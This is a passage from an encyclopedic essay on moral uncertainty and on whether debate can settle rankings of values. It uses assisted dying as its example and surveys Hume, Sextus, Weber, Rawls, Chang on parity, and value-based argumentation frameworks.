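# Moral uncertainty and whether debate can settle which ranking of values is right

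## The argument and the ideas it relies on

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right or valuable that remains when a person knows the ordinary facts. A doctor may know a patient's diagnosis, prognosis and wishes and still not know whether it would be right to help the patient die. People usually try to reduce this uncertainty by arguing, with others or with themselves. According to one old line of thought, an ethical view is a set of values in order of priority, and debate can show what an order implies but not which order is right. On this view, arguing must fail where disagreement is deepest. Whether debate can settle the order is mostly a question for metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgments are and whether anyone can know them to be true.

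Assisted dying is a good test case. Suppose Ruth and Daniel both care about protecting life, relieving suffering, and autonomy (a person's control over their own life). Ruth puts autonomy first, then relief of suffering, then the protection of life. Daniel ranks them in the reverse order. A mentally competent woman with a few weeks to live, in pain that drugs do not control, asks her doctor for help to die. Ruth and Daniel agree on every fact of the case, but Ruth thinks it is permissible for the doctor to help and Daniel thinks it is wrong. Each has reached a verdict, meaning a judgment about a particular act or policy, and each verdict rests on a ranking of values, meaning a set of values in order of priority.

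Actual disputes often mix disagreements about facts with disagreements about values. On 11 September 2026 the House of Commons rejected, by 286 votes to 270, a bill to let adults in England and Wales with less than six months to live apply for an assisted death. An almost identical bill had passed the year before by 23 votes. Much of the opposition described in the Associated Press report *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales* (2026) concerned facts and safeguards. Critics feared coercion of vulnerable people, and Zubir Ahmed, a cancer surgeon and member of parliament, said that his own six-month prognoses are wrong as often as they are right. The Catholic archbishop Richard Moth, however, called the bill "wrong in principle". Nugent (2026), who supports the bill, adds in *UK End of Life Bill falls* that several members stressed that they were voting on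 this particular bill and not on assisted dying as such. This is a reason not to treat the vote as a count of Ruths and Daniels. The argument below concerns only cases where people agree on the facts but rank the values differently.

### The premises

1. An ethical view is a ranking of values.
2. Debate can correct mistakes of fact and logic within a ranking.
3. Debate cannot show that one ranking is better than another.
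4. People hold different rankings.
5. The record of unresolved moral disputes bears this out.

The conclusion is that moral argument is unproductive.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that debate cannot show one ranking of values to be better than another. It also requires that people's rankings differ. If everyone shared Ruth's ranking, the claim about debate would matter little, because better facts and better logic could bring everyone to the same verdicts. The appeal to the historical record is evidence for the other premises, so someone could give it up and still defend them on other grounds.

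### Values, facts and Hume's gap

A thing has instrumental value if it is worth having for what it leads to, and final value if it is worth having for its own sake. The online essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* ("terminal" here means final) separates the two with a small model of choice. A man's sister has pneumonia. He gives the outcome in which she lives a utility of 1 and the outcome in which she dies a utility of 0. He believes she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. The expected utility of an action A is the sum, over all outcomes O, of the utility of each outcome times its probability given the action:

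EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

Penicillin scores 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3, so he gives the drug. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would stop valuing the drug but care about his sister as much as before. Everyone grants that debate can correct the probabilities, but the premise that it cannot correct the utilities is disputed.

It is often hard to tell whether people value something for its own sake or for what it leads to. Two people who disagree about banning guns may both want less crime and differ only about what a ban would do, and less crime is itself valued for the lives it saves. The same difficulty arises with autonomy, which someone might value because patients usually judge their own interests best. A speech that Nugent reports from the September debate is direct evidence about whether they do. Ashley Dalton, a member of parliament with incurable cancer,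 said that in the depression after her diagnosis she had thought it might be fairer on everyone if she died soon, and that her feelings later changed. If Ruth instead values autonomy for its own sake, Dalton's story may persuade her to want a waiting period or a psychiatric assessment, but it gives her no obvious reason to move autonomy down her list.

The best-known reason for thinking that facts could never change a ranking of values comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he observes that writers on morality begin with what is and is not the case, then shift without notice to what ought and ought not to be. He argues that "ought" expresses a new relation, and that these writers should explain how it could follow from premises that do not contain it. Just before this passage, he asks the reader to examine a wilful murder from every side and look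 for the fact we call vice. He says the reader will find motives, passions, choices and thoughts, but will find the vice only by looking inward, where there is a feeling of disapproval.

Hume's gap is narrower than people often assume, covering only the step from purely factual premises to a moral conclusion. Ruth and Daniel start from moral premises, since they already agree that life, autonomy and relief from pain all matter, and they presumably agree on many verdicts too. Reasoning from those shared judgments to a ranking of the three values would not require deriving an "ought" from an "is". To rule out such reasoning, a defender of the argument has to show that the shared judgments are too few or too vague to favour either ranking, and nothing in Hume's paragraph establishes that. In a later work, the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume noted that someone could cite the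 many moral disputes of common life as a sign that reason does discern moral distinctions, on the grounds that people would hardly dispute so much if there were nothing for reason to find.

### What sort of disagreement it is

Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. For a realist, Ruth and Daniel hold conflicting beliefs and cannot both be right, just like two people who disagree about whether the Earth is more than four thousand years old. Non-cognitivism is the view that moral judgments express attitudes or commands rather than beliefs. A. J. Ayer, Charles Stevenson and R. M. Hare developed theories of this kind in the twentieth century. On one version, Ruth and Daniel disagree because they want things that cannot both happen. Relativists hold that moral judgments are true or false only relative to the standards of a person or group. In the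 crudest form of relativism, Ruth's verdict reports that she approves and Daniel's reports that he does not. Both reports can be true, so the disagreement seems to vanish, which many philosophers consider an objection to relativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) explains that relativists can answer by borrowing the non-cognitivist's idea that the disagreement is a clash of attitudes.

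The argument can work even if realism is true. A realist could accept that debate cannot show which ranking is right by holding that a right ranking exists but humans cannot discover it. Few realists want to take this position. Russ Shafer-Landau, himself a realist, calls it coherent but says it has "about zero appeal". A relativist can accept that debate settles a great deal between people who share standards.

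Disagreement does not refute realism by itself either. J. L. Mackie, who denied that there are any moral facts, argued in 1977 that moral codes vary because they reflect ways of life. On his account, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. He may well be right, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, his explanation is neutral on whether moral facts exist. To use disagreement as a direct objection to realism, a critic needs both something like David Wiggins's principle that a truth will "under favourable circumstances command convergence" and evidence that the circumstances have been favourable.

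For this reason philosophers single out radical disagreement, which is moral disagreement that would persist under the best conditions for inquiry people could hope for. The parties would have the relevant facts, reason well, and be free of bias and self-interest. Even if we stipulate that Ruth and Daniel agree on the facts of one case, their disagreement may not be radical. Daniel may never have sat with a dying relative, and Ruth may never have asked what her ranking implies for people who want to die but are not ill. Surveys and historical cases can help show how many real disagreements are radical, but philosophers disagree about what counts as a shortcoming in how people form moral judgments. Some think emotion distorts moral judgment, while others think it can help people judge well.

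Ruth can be unsure of her ranking whichever of these metaethical views she holds. She might have a credence (a degree of confidence from 0 to 1) of 0.7 that autonomy comes first. Better medicine could reduce Ahmed's doubt about prognosis, but not Ruth's doubt about her ranking. Janet Daby, who had earlier backed assisted dying, voted against the September bill after nightmares about death and told the Commons that she had not been "entirely comfortable" with her former position. That may be a case of moral uncertainty, though the Associated Press account allows other readings. How a person ought to choose when morally uncertain is a separate problem, with its own literature on decision rules.

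### Sextus and Weber

The argument's oldest full source is Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic who probably lived in the second or third century CE. He set conflicting customs and opinions against one another, including some about life and death. He reports that certain Thracians sang dirges around a newborn child, that Epicurus thought death was nothing to us, and that some poets thought death better than living. He concluded that death is not dreadful by nature, nor life good by nature. Harland (2022), in *Mediterranean peoples*, a modernised translation with commentary, warns that many of the reports about foreign peoples are dubious. The argument could still work without them, because the Greek philosophers disagreed enough among themselves.

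The argument is vulnerable if one of its premises is weak. In the sceptics' version, which Diogenes Laertius summarizes in *Vitae philosophorum*, anything good by nature would have to be good for everyone, as snow is cold to everyone. Yet Epicurus thought pleasure good and Antisthenes thought it bad. But their disagreement does not show that the value of pleasure differs between them, because one of them may be wrong.

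Sextus Empiricus gives a better argument in the *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, one that can challenge any claim, however much or little people disagree about it. Suppose Ruth defends putting autonomy first by saying that a life has value only for the person living it, and Daniel asks why he should accept that. Ruth can give a further reason, but that will need another, and so on without end. She can argue in a circle by appealing to autonomy again. Or she can assume her starting point, in which case Daniel may assume the opposite with just as much right. This is close to the modern claim that debate cannot settle which ranking of values is right. But Sextus applied the argument to every subject, including the objects of the senses. If it undermines Ruth's claim, it also undermines the oncologist's claim that the tumour is growing. Anyone who trusts oncology but distrusts moral argument needs a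 further reason why the regress is fatal only in ethics.

The German sociologist Max Weber confined the claim to values in his 1917 lecture *Science as a Vocation*. Medicine, he said, is based on the presupposition that doctors should preserve life and reduce suffering. Doctors therefore keep a mortally ill man alive even when he begs for release, without asking whether his life is worth living. Weber argued that no science can answer that question, because the "value spheres" stand in "irreconcilable conflict". He compared them to warring gods, among whom each person has to choose. He illustrated this conflict more than he proved it. His examples show that a thing can be beautiful without being good, or holy without being beautiful. This establishes that values are distinct, but leaves open whether anyone could have good reason to rank one above another.

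### Unsettled, impossible to settle, useless

People who find the argument persuasive often run three claims together: that moral disputes have not been settled, that they cannot be settled, and that arguing about them is therefore useless. *Reminder*, a post on an internet forum, calls morality "a famously unsolved problem" because no complete and consistent framework has won everyone's agreement, then adds that it "may even be unsolvable". The lack of agreement is evidence only for the first claim. The post does not conclude that debate is useless, and it asks for more work on metaethics.

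"Settled" is ambiguous. The Commons vote settled the law for the time being, but the bill's sponsor, Lauren Edwards, said that parliament would return to the issue, and the health-law professor Alexandra Mullock (2026), in *Comment*, judged the debate far from over. Setting the law aside, a dispute may be settled because everyone agrees, or because the arguments give sufficient reason for one side, whoever accepts them. For example, Ruth could have the better case and never convince Daniel. The historical record mostly shows a lack of agreement, whereas the disputed premise is about reasons.

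To conclude that these disputes cannot be settled because they have not been settled, one must also assume, roughly, that argument would have settled them by now if it could. Derek Parfit gave a reason to doubt this assumption in 1984. People had pursued secular moral reasoning for only a short time, he wrote, and religion had constrained moral inquiry before that, much as it had once constrained natural science. Self-interest may also slow progress, since people resist moral views that condemn what they want to do. The assumption gets some support from the fact that utilitarians and Kantians have studied each other's arguments for generations without converging. Brian Leiter is among those who give such disputes between philosophers special weight. Parfit's point is a reason for patience, but neither it nor the long disagreement shows whether there is an answer.

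Sextus himself did not take this step, and his official position was that the question remained open. He wrote at the start of the *Outlines* that any investigation ends in a discovery, a denial that discovery is possible, or further searching. He attributed the denial to a rival school and the searching to his own, the sceptics, who "go on inquiring" in R. G. Bury's translation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) records that scholars dispute how sincere this search was, because the sceptics were also skilled at finding an equal argument against every argument.

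Weber held that conflicts between ultimate values cannot be settled, but he still thought them worth discussing. To conclude that arguing about them is useless, one must also assume that argument is worth having only if it settles which ranking is right. Weber rejected that assumption. He said a teacher can make students face facts that are inconvenient for their own party, show them what means their ends require and what side effects follow, and work out which ultimate positions are consistent with a practical stand. Such a teacher could ask Daniel whether he accepts that the dying woman must go on suffering against her will, and could ask Ruth, who puts autonomy first, whether a healthy thirty-year-old who is tired of life has the same claim on a doctor's help. If Ruth says no, she learns that her ranking differs somewhat from the one she described.

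A defender of the argument may answer that "unproductive" only means "unable to show which ranking is right". On that reading, the conclusion repeats the third premise and gives Ruth and Daniel no reason to stop talking.

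## What it means to treat an ethical view as a ranking of values

If an ethical view is a ranking of values, then Ruth's ethical view is her list, with autonomy at the top. But ranking values can mean several things, and Ruth's verdict on the dying woman may depend on which one she means.

### Kinds of order

Ruth's list is a strict total order, which means that one of any two values on it ranks above the other and that the ranking is transitive. Since autonomy ranks above relief of suffering, and relief of suffering ranks above life, autonomy ranks above life. Three values allow six such rankings, because there are three candidates for the top place, two for the next and one for the last. A list of n values allows n! rankings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so ten values allow 3,628,800. Two people ranking ten values could easily disagree somewhere, so the premise that people hold different rankings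 is easy to satisfy. It matters more whether they differ in places that change their verdicts.

An order with ties lets values share a place. Someone might rank autonomy and relief of suffering equally, and both above life. If ties are allowed, three values can be ordered in 13 ways: the six without ties, six with one tied pair, and one with all three tied.

A partial order can leave some pairs unranked. Someone might be sure that autonomy ranks above life, but hold that relief of suffering has no definite place relative to either. This differs from a tie, because this person ranks autonomy above life. If relief of suffering were tied with both, they would have to be tied with each other.

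### From an order to a verdict

The doctor has to choose between acts, and each act may do well by some values and badly by others, so she needs a rule for getting from an order of values to a verdict. Under lexical priority, the act that does best by the highest value is chosen, and lower values only break ties. The name comes from dictionaries, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters match. Under weighting, each value has a numerical weight, and an act's total is found by multiplying its score on each value by that value's weight and adding the results. Enough of a lower value can then outweigh a little of a higher one.

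Suppose two policies, X and Y, have these scores out of 10:

| | Liberty | Welfare | Equality | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 9 | 9 | 2.5 + 2.7 + 1.8 = 7.0 |
| Y | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 3.5 |

Under lexical priority with liberty first, Y wins because it scores 6 on liberty to X's 5, and nothing else counts. With the weights in the table, liberty still has the largest weight, but X wins by a wide margin. X trails by 1 point on liberty and leads by 8 on both welfare and equality, so it wins whenever liberty has less than 8/9 of the total weight. Someone could give liberty seven times as much weight as welfare and equality combined and still choose X.

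Putting liberty first does not determine whether someone will prefer X or Y. Two people who rank the values in the same order can disagree because one uses lexical priority and the other uses weights. People can also agree despite ranking the values differently. Someone who puts welfare first, with weights of 0.3 for liberty, 0.4 for welfare and 0.3 for equality, scores X at 7.8 and Y at 2.5, and so prefers X, as does the person who puts liberty first and uses weights.

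The two rules also need different information. Ordinal information gives only the order of the options, while cardinal information also includes the size of the gaps between them. Economists often use ordinal numbers. In an example from *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), a consumer chooses three apples and four oranges when five apples and two oranges cost no more. Any two numbers can represent that preference as long as the chosen bundle gets the larger one, and the size of the gap between them has no meaning.

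Lexical priority needs only ordinal information, such as the fact that Y offers more liberty than X. Weighting requires cardinal information, and a point of liberty must also be comparable with a point of welfare. If the liberty scores showed only that Y offers more, one could write them as 5 and 60 instead of 5 and 6. Lexical priority would still favour Y, but the weighted totals would now be 7.0 for X and 30.5 for Y. Anyone who is unsure between several rankings and wants to combine them faces the same difficulty.

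Lexical priority is sometimes equivalent to weighting with very unequal weights. If all scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, weights in the ratio 121 : 11 : 1 always give the lexical result, because one point of liberty is worth 121 and the other two values can offset at most 120. If scores can take any value in between, no set of weights always gives the lexical result, because for any weights, some lead in liberty is too small to outweigh the other values. Under lexical priority, a policy with 5.0001 on liberty and nothing on the other values would beat X, though few people who say "liberty first" have such a result in mind.

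If values can tie, we also have to choose a rule for comparing plans. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) propose a way for robots to choose between plans. They sort values into levels that can each hold several values, and lower levels only break ties. Within a level, plans can be compared by counting how many values each satisfies, or by checking whether one satisfies every value the other does and at least one more. Suppose someone puts autonomy and life together at the top, with relief of suffering below. Helping the woman to die satisfies autonomy and relief of suffering, while refusing satisfies life. By counting, each act satisfies one value at the top level, so relief of suffering breaks the tie in favour of helping. By the second method, neither act satisfies the top-level value that the other does, so neither ranks above the other and relief of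 suffering is never considered.

### Rawls's priority problem

The best-known modern theory that puts principles in lexical order is the one the philosopher John Rawls (1999) sets out in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971. Rawls starts from the fact that people usually balance competing principles by judgment, one case at a time. He calls the question of how to order or weigh the principles the priority problem. He writes that if people balance them in similar ways, it does not matter in practice that they cannot state the rule they follow, but if they balance them differently, the basis for deciding between their claims is obscure. He considers solving the problem either by adopting a single overall principle, as utilitarians do, or by putting several principles in lexical order.

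Rawls ranks his principles of justice lexically. Equal basic liberties come first, including the right to vote, freedom of speech and assembly, and liberty of conscience. Fair equality of opportunity comes next, followed by the requirement that social and economic inequalities benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Under this ranking, no gain in wealth can justify taking away someone's vote. His first priority rule, which Pomona College's *Rawls's Principles of Justice* reproduces, is that liberty may be restricted only for the sake of liberty. A less extensive liberty must strengthen the whole system of liberties that everyone shares, and a less than equal liberty must be acceptable to those who have less of it.

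Even here the order does not settle every question, because the top place belongs to a family of liberties that can conflict. A cap on election spending restricts some political speech and may make the vote worth more to poorer citizens. To decide whether the cap strengthens the system of liberties as a whole, someone has to weigh liberties against each other, and the priority rule does not supply the weights. Rawls also limits the order to the basic institutions of a society and warns against confusing principles for institutions with principles for individuals, so Ruth and Daniel could both accept his theory and still disagree about what the doctor should do.

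Rawls did not think his order was exactly right. He writes that a lexical order "cannot be strictly correct", though it may be a good approximation under special conditions, and he finds it disheartening how little anyone can say about priority rules. He aimed to reduce the reliance on intuitive judgment, not to eliminate it. This is awkward for anyone who holds that every ethical view is a lexical ranking, because Rawls gave the most developed example of one and did not believe that even his own view was strictly lexical.

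### Which ethical theories fit

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, offer a more general test. They start with a theory's verdicts about which of the available options are permissible in each situation. They then ask whether one ordering of all the options could produce those verdicts, so that the permissible options in each situation are the highest-ranked ones available.

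Some reasonable views fail this test. In an example that Dietrich and List take from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite guest never takes the biggest piece of cake. If there is a big, a medium and a small piece, the guest may take either the medium or the small one, so those two must be tied. But when only the medium and small pieces are offered, the guest must take the small one, so it must rank above the medium one. The guest's choices therefore don't fit any single ordering of the pieces.

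One could answer that "the medium piece when a bigger one is on offer" is a different option from "the medium piece when it is the biggest". This is sensible, but if the description includes every feature of the situation, each option occurs in only one situation, and an ordering can reproduce any set of verdicts. Such an ordering only restates the verdicts. The claim that every ethical view is a ranking therefore risks being false or empty, depending on how freely its defenders may redescribe the options.

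Dietrich and List's format has two parts: a list of the properties that matter in each situation, and a relation that determines which sets of properties outweigh which others. A ranking of values provides much less information. Ruth's list places autonomy above relief of suffering and above life individually, but it doesn't specify whether autonomy outweighs the two together. It would under lexical priority, but might not under weighting.

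Utilitarianism fits the model trivially. In its standard form, only welfare has final value, so there is only one possible ranking. Utilitarians disagree with each other about other matters, such as what welfare consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* points out that "welfare" may be a name for a group of things, such as pleasure, health and a sense of achievement, in which case a theory of welfare would contain several values. John Stuart Mill thought that intellectual pleasures outweigh any quantity of bodily pleasure. On one reading, this puts two values in lexical order within a theory that appears to have only one.

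The view of the British philosopher W. D. Ross is harder to treat as a ranking. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he listed several prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty opposes them. They include keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, helping others and not harming them. Ross thought the duty not to harm was generally stricter than the duty to help, but he denied that the whole list has a general ranking. Someone should break a trivial appointment to help the victims of an accident, but a small favour to a stranger does not justify breaking a solemn promise. A lexical order that always puts promises above help, or help above promises, gets one of these cases wrong. Weighting can get both right, since the stakes differ, but Ross offered no weights and thought that people have to judge each case. Philosophers usually cite Ross as the model pluralist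 about duties, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most read him as holding that goodness is a single property.

A ranking of values can also fail to express constraints on the agent. Many people believe that a person must not violate someone's rights even to prevent more violations by others. Ranking rights first does not express this belief, because someone who wants as few violations as possible can also rank rights first. Daniel's ranking has the same ambiguity. Suppose that if the doctor refuses, two other patients will lose hope of getting help later and kill themselves while they still can. Daniel should want the doctor to help if "the protection of life" means that as few people as possible die early, but to refuse if it means that doctors must not help to end lives.

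Dietrich and List show that changing only the weighing relation can change which acts a theory permits. Consider two versions of a theory on which the only things that matter are the rights that the agent would violate. On one version, fewer violations are always better, so an agent who must choose between one violation and two may commit the one. On a stricter version, only an option with no violations is ever permissible, so the same agent has no permissible option and faces a moral dilemma.

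Virtue ethicists do not usually begin with a list of values. Many hold that the right act is what a virtuous person would do in the circumstances, and that it takes practical wisdom to see whether a situation calls for honesty or tact. Dietrich and List's format can cover theories like this by letting the properties that matter change with the situation. It still describes what matters and how it matters, but there need not be one ranking that applies in every case. Grandi and colleagues say their own lexical model is probably the most natural fit for pluralistic consequentialism, the view that acts are right because of their results and that results can be good in several ways.

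A verdict also doesn't reliably show which ranking produced it. A third person could agree with Ruth that the doctor may help, but for a different reason, because he puts relief of suffering first. Dietrich and List point out that theories can agree on every verdict while giving different reasons. Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of consequentialism, Kantian ethics and contractualism come close to this kind of agreement, and he compared their proponents to people climbing the same mountain on different sides.

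### Can every pair of options be ranked?

A more radical objection is that for some choices no right order exists. Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth-century historian of ideas, argued that there are many ultimate values, that they conflict, and that no common measure can rank them. He was not a relativist, since he thought liberty and equality are both genuinely valuable, but he also thought a society that gains much of one may have to lose some of the other.

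Regret is part of the evidence for this kind of pluralism. Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker argued that a person who has chosen rightly can reasonably regret what she gave up. Her regret would be odd if she had simply chosen more of a single good over less of it. But the argument shows at most that values differ in kind. Someone who breaks a promise to save a life may regret breaking it without doubting that saving the life was better.

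Calling two things "incommensurable" can mean that they lack a common unit of measurement, or that they are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, notes that no unit measures what an apple pie and a lifetime achievement each add to a person's well-being, yet the achievement obviously adds more. So even if Berlin is right that values have no common measure, people may still be able to rank them. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* also stresses that incomparability is a relation between options, not between values. If one policy does better than another by liberty, welfare and equality, it is better overall, even if nobody can rank the three values.

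The main argument that some options really are incomparable is the small-improvement argument. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang illustrates it with a career as a lawyer and one as a philosopher, specified so that neither seems better.

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the philosophical one.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 in salary is better than the legal career without it.
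3. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is still not better than the philosophical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so the improved legal career would be better than the philosophical one. It is not, so the two careers are not equally good.

So neither career is better than the other, and they are not equally good either. The small improvement did not make the improved career better than the other, as it would have if the two had been equally good.

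An opponent can reply that one of the careers is better, or that they are exactly equal, and that people just cannot tell. Chang answers with cases in which ignorance seems impossible. If someone tastes coffee and tea and finds that neither tastes better to her, her judgment settles the matter. A slightly more fragrant tea tastes better to her than the original tea but still no better than the coffee. This argument is convincing for drinks but harder to extend to ethics, because a moral realist will not accept that Ruth's judgment settles whether autonomy matters more than life.

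Chang's other answer uses the example of an appointments committee that studies the work of two philosophers at length and concludes that neither has shown more talent. She takes this careful conclusion as positive evidence that neither is better. But ignorance can also explain it. People can easily see that one more good paper improves a candidate's record, but comparing that record with a very different one is much harder, so they would reach the same judgments even if one candidate were slightly better. Chang replies that judgments like the committee's are very common, and that anyone who calls them all mistaken must explain where people go wrong. The difficulty of comparing unlike things is at least the start of an explanation.

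Chang thinks that two things can compare in a fourth way, besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity, so she does not conclude that the two careers are incomparable. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative. A series of sculptors runs from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one called Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang argues that one small change in a single respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. She applies this at each step back up the series and concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. Since none of the three usual relations holds between them, they must be on a par.

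The argument resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. Chang argues that her cases are not merely vague. John Broome and others think they are vague, and that there may be no fact about which career is better, just as there may be no fact about how many grains make a heap.

These explanations have different consequences for the claim that an ethical view is a ranking. If the explanation is ignorance, a complete order exists and people are uncertain about parts of it. If it is vagueness, several complete orders are equally acceptable. If some options are incomparable, the correct order of options is partial. If some are on a par, even a partial order is inadequate, because it doesn't distinguish parity from incomparability.

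### An argument that there are no gaps

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, argue that incomparability conflicts with two plausible principles about risk. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and remain so if the artist's life is slightly improved. Someone has to choose between two lotteries in which a coin toss decides the lives of two people, Anna and Ben.

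| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Anna artist, Ben banker | Anna banker, Ben artist |
| Lottery 2 | Both improved artists | Both bankers |

In Lottery 1, Anna has an even chance of the banker's life or the ordinary artist's life. Lottery 2 replaces the ordinary artist's life with the improved one. Both Anna and Ben have better prospects in Lottery 2, so it is better overall by the principle that Tarsney and colleagues call Personal Good, which holds that a lottery is better if it gives everyone better prospects.

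Lottery 1 always produces one artist and one banker, while Lottery 2 produces either two improved artists or two bankers. If the two lives are incomparable, it seems that neither outcome of Lottery 2 is better than either outcome of Lottery 1. Under the other principle, Negative Dominance, a lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than some outcome of the other. So Lottery 2 is not better. Anyone who accepts both principles, along with some modest assumptions about how the value of lives affects the value of outcomes, must deny that the two lives are incomparable.

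Tarsney and colleagues extend the argument from single lives to groups of people. The extended argument challenges the view that some trade-offs between total welfare and equality have no answer, a view closer to what Berlin had in mind.

The argument is valid, but a defender of incomparability can reject one of the principles. Some egalitarians already reject Personal Good, because they care about how equal people end up and not just about their chances. Tarsney and colleagues think it is more natural to reject Negative Dominance, and they explain why that might be reasonable. If the artist's life is at least as good as the banker's, two improved artists are better than one artist and one banker. If the banker's life is better, two bankers are better than one of each. So some outcome of Lottery 2 is better than the outcomes of Lottery 1 however the two lives compare, and the comparison only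 determines which one. This reply suits people who, like Broome, think several complete orders are acceptable, but it is less attractive to someone who thinks every complete order would be a mistake.

The two principles also conflict in some cases with infinitely many possible outcomes, even when every outcome can be ranked. At least one of them must therefore have exceptions, and Tarsney and colleagues admit that this weakens the case for relying on both. The argument makes it harder to believe in incomparability, but people who find the small-improvement argument persuasive can accept the consequences. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) responds to another argument, from Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl. They argue that nothing is incomparable in value, partly on the grounds that anything good is better than anything that is not good.

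*Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) presents a proof by the philosopher Amanda Askell that two attractive principles rule out a complete ranking of worlds with infinite populations. One is that a world is better if it is better for some people and worse for nobody. The other is that reshuffling who is who in the same way in both worlds does not change how they compare.

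Suppose two worlds contain the same two separate, infinite groups of people. Only the first group is happy in the first world, and only the second group is happy in the second. Swapping the groups turns each world into the other, so neither can be better, and if the ranking is complete they must be equally good. A third world is like the first, except that some of the first group are unhappy, while infinitely many of them are still happy. By the same swapping argument, the third world is as good as the second. The first and third worlds would then be equally good, which contradicts the principle about making some people better off. Someone who keeps both principles has to accept that the ranking is incomplete. Ruth and Daniel do not have to deal with infinite populations, but anyone who insists that a rational ranking must be complete has to say which principle to drop.

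### What an order leaves out

Even if everything were comparable, Ruth's list would not be enough to guide the doctor. She also has to specify what each value is and how to tell when there is more of it. *Measure of Morality* (2025) makes this point about equality, noting that it is easy to say that perfect equality is better than inequality but much harder to compare different kinds of inequality. Suppose four people could have 0, 5, 5 and 10 units of some good, or 1, 1, 9 and 9, for a total of 20 in each case. The second distribution is more equal if we measure the gap between the best off and the worst off, which is 8 rather than 10. The first is more equal if we measure the average difference between two people, which is 5 rather than about 5.3. Two people who both put equality first and use lexical priority could therefore reach opposite verdicts.

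Autonomy has the same problem. Ruth has to decide whether a request made during the depression that follows a diagnosis is fully autonomous, and whether a waiting period reduces a patient's control over her life or protects it. She needs a rule for trade-offs, with weights if she does not want the smallest difference in autonomy to decide every case. She also has to say whether the doctor should promote autonomy in general or respect this patient's. If she thinks some options are incomparable, she needs a view about what a person may do when choosing between them.

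Many ethical views that people hold are therefore more than a ranking of values. Most include some priorities among values, often incomplete ones, which yield verdicts over some range of choices once a person has added measures of those values and a rule for conflicts. A defender of the argument must then show that debate cannot settle the measures or the rule, as well as the order. Ruth might struggle to explain why autonomy ranks above life, yet have good reasons for thinking that a decision made in despair is less autonomous than one made a month later.

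## What argument can settle while the rankings stay fixed

Ruth ranks autonomy higher than Daniel does. Even if neither could ever persuade the other to move it, they might still come to agree about what the doctor should do. A person's verdict depends on the arguments and facts she has considered as well as on her ranking, and debate can supply more of both.

### Shared values, different orders

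The legal philosopher Chaïm Perelman thought that people who disagree about what to do often hold the same values. In *The New Rhetoric* (1969), he and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca write that many audiences (groups that speakers want to persuade) share most values and differ mainly in how they rank them. People can hold several values without ranking them until they can't pursue them all at once. Their ranking then determines which value they sacrifice.

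One of the book's examples is the choice between certainty and importance in scholarship. The Greek orator Isocrates thought a reasonable opinion about useful things was better than exact knowledge of useless ones. The French philosopher Jules Lachelier leaned the other way when he told a colleague that he had chosen a more limited thesis subject, "that is to say, more serious". Presumably both men would have preferred knowledge that was both important and certain.

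Perelman originally looked for a logic of value judgments but, according to ICAR's *Values 1*, a reference entry on his work, concluded that there isn't one. He thought people can only rank conflicting values, whereas when two factual claims contradict each other, at least one is false and people can discard it. This comes close to the premise that debate cannot show which ranking is right, but Perelman did not conclude that argument is useless, and went on to study how people justify their choices to one another.

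### A model of argument between audiences

The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon turned Perelman's observation into a formal model. *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) gives the example of a dispute over taxes. One side wants to raise them to promote equality and the other wants to lower them to promote enterprise. Both sides agree about what each policy would do and think equality and enterprise are both good, but they disagree about which matters more.

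The model builds on a simpler one that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. Dung's model consists of a set of arguments and a list of which attack which, and it ignores their content. A person may accept an argument only if, for every argument that attacks it, she accepts one that attacks the attacker. A defensible position is a set of arguments that do not attack each other and that together answer every attack from outside, where adding any further arguments would break one of these conditions. If two arguments attack each other and no others bear on them, there are two defensible positions and no reason to prefer either.

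Bench-Capon adds values to supply the missing reason. A value-based argumentation framework has five parts:

- a finite set of arguments
- a list of which arguments attack which
- a set of values
- a function, val, that assigns to each argument the one value that accepting it would promote or defend
- a set of audiences, each of which is a ranking of the values

In Dung's model every attack succeeds, but here success depends on the audience. Argument X defeats argument Y for an audience if X attacks Y and the audience does not rank the value Y promotes above the value X promotes. If both arguments promote the same value, the attack always succeeds.

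An audience can accept both an argument and an objection that fails to defeat it. *Value-based Argumentation* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2021) gives the example of Sarah, who cannot afford a holiday if she buys a new car. She can accept this and still go on holiday, because she cares more about the holiday and can keep her old car.

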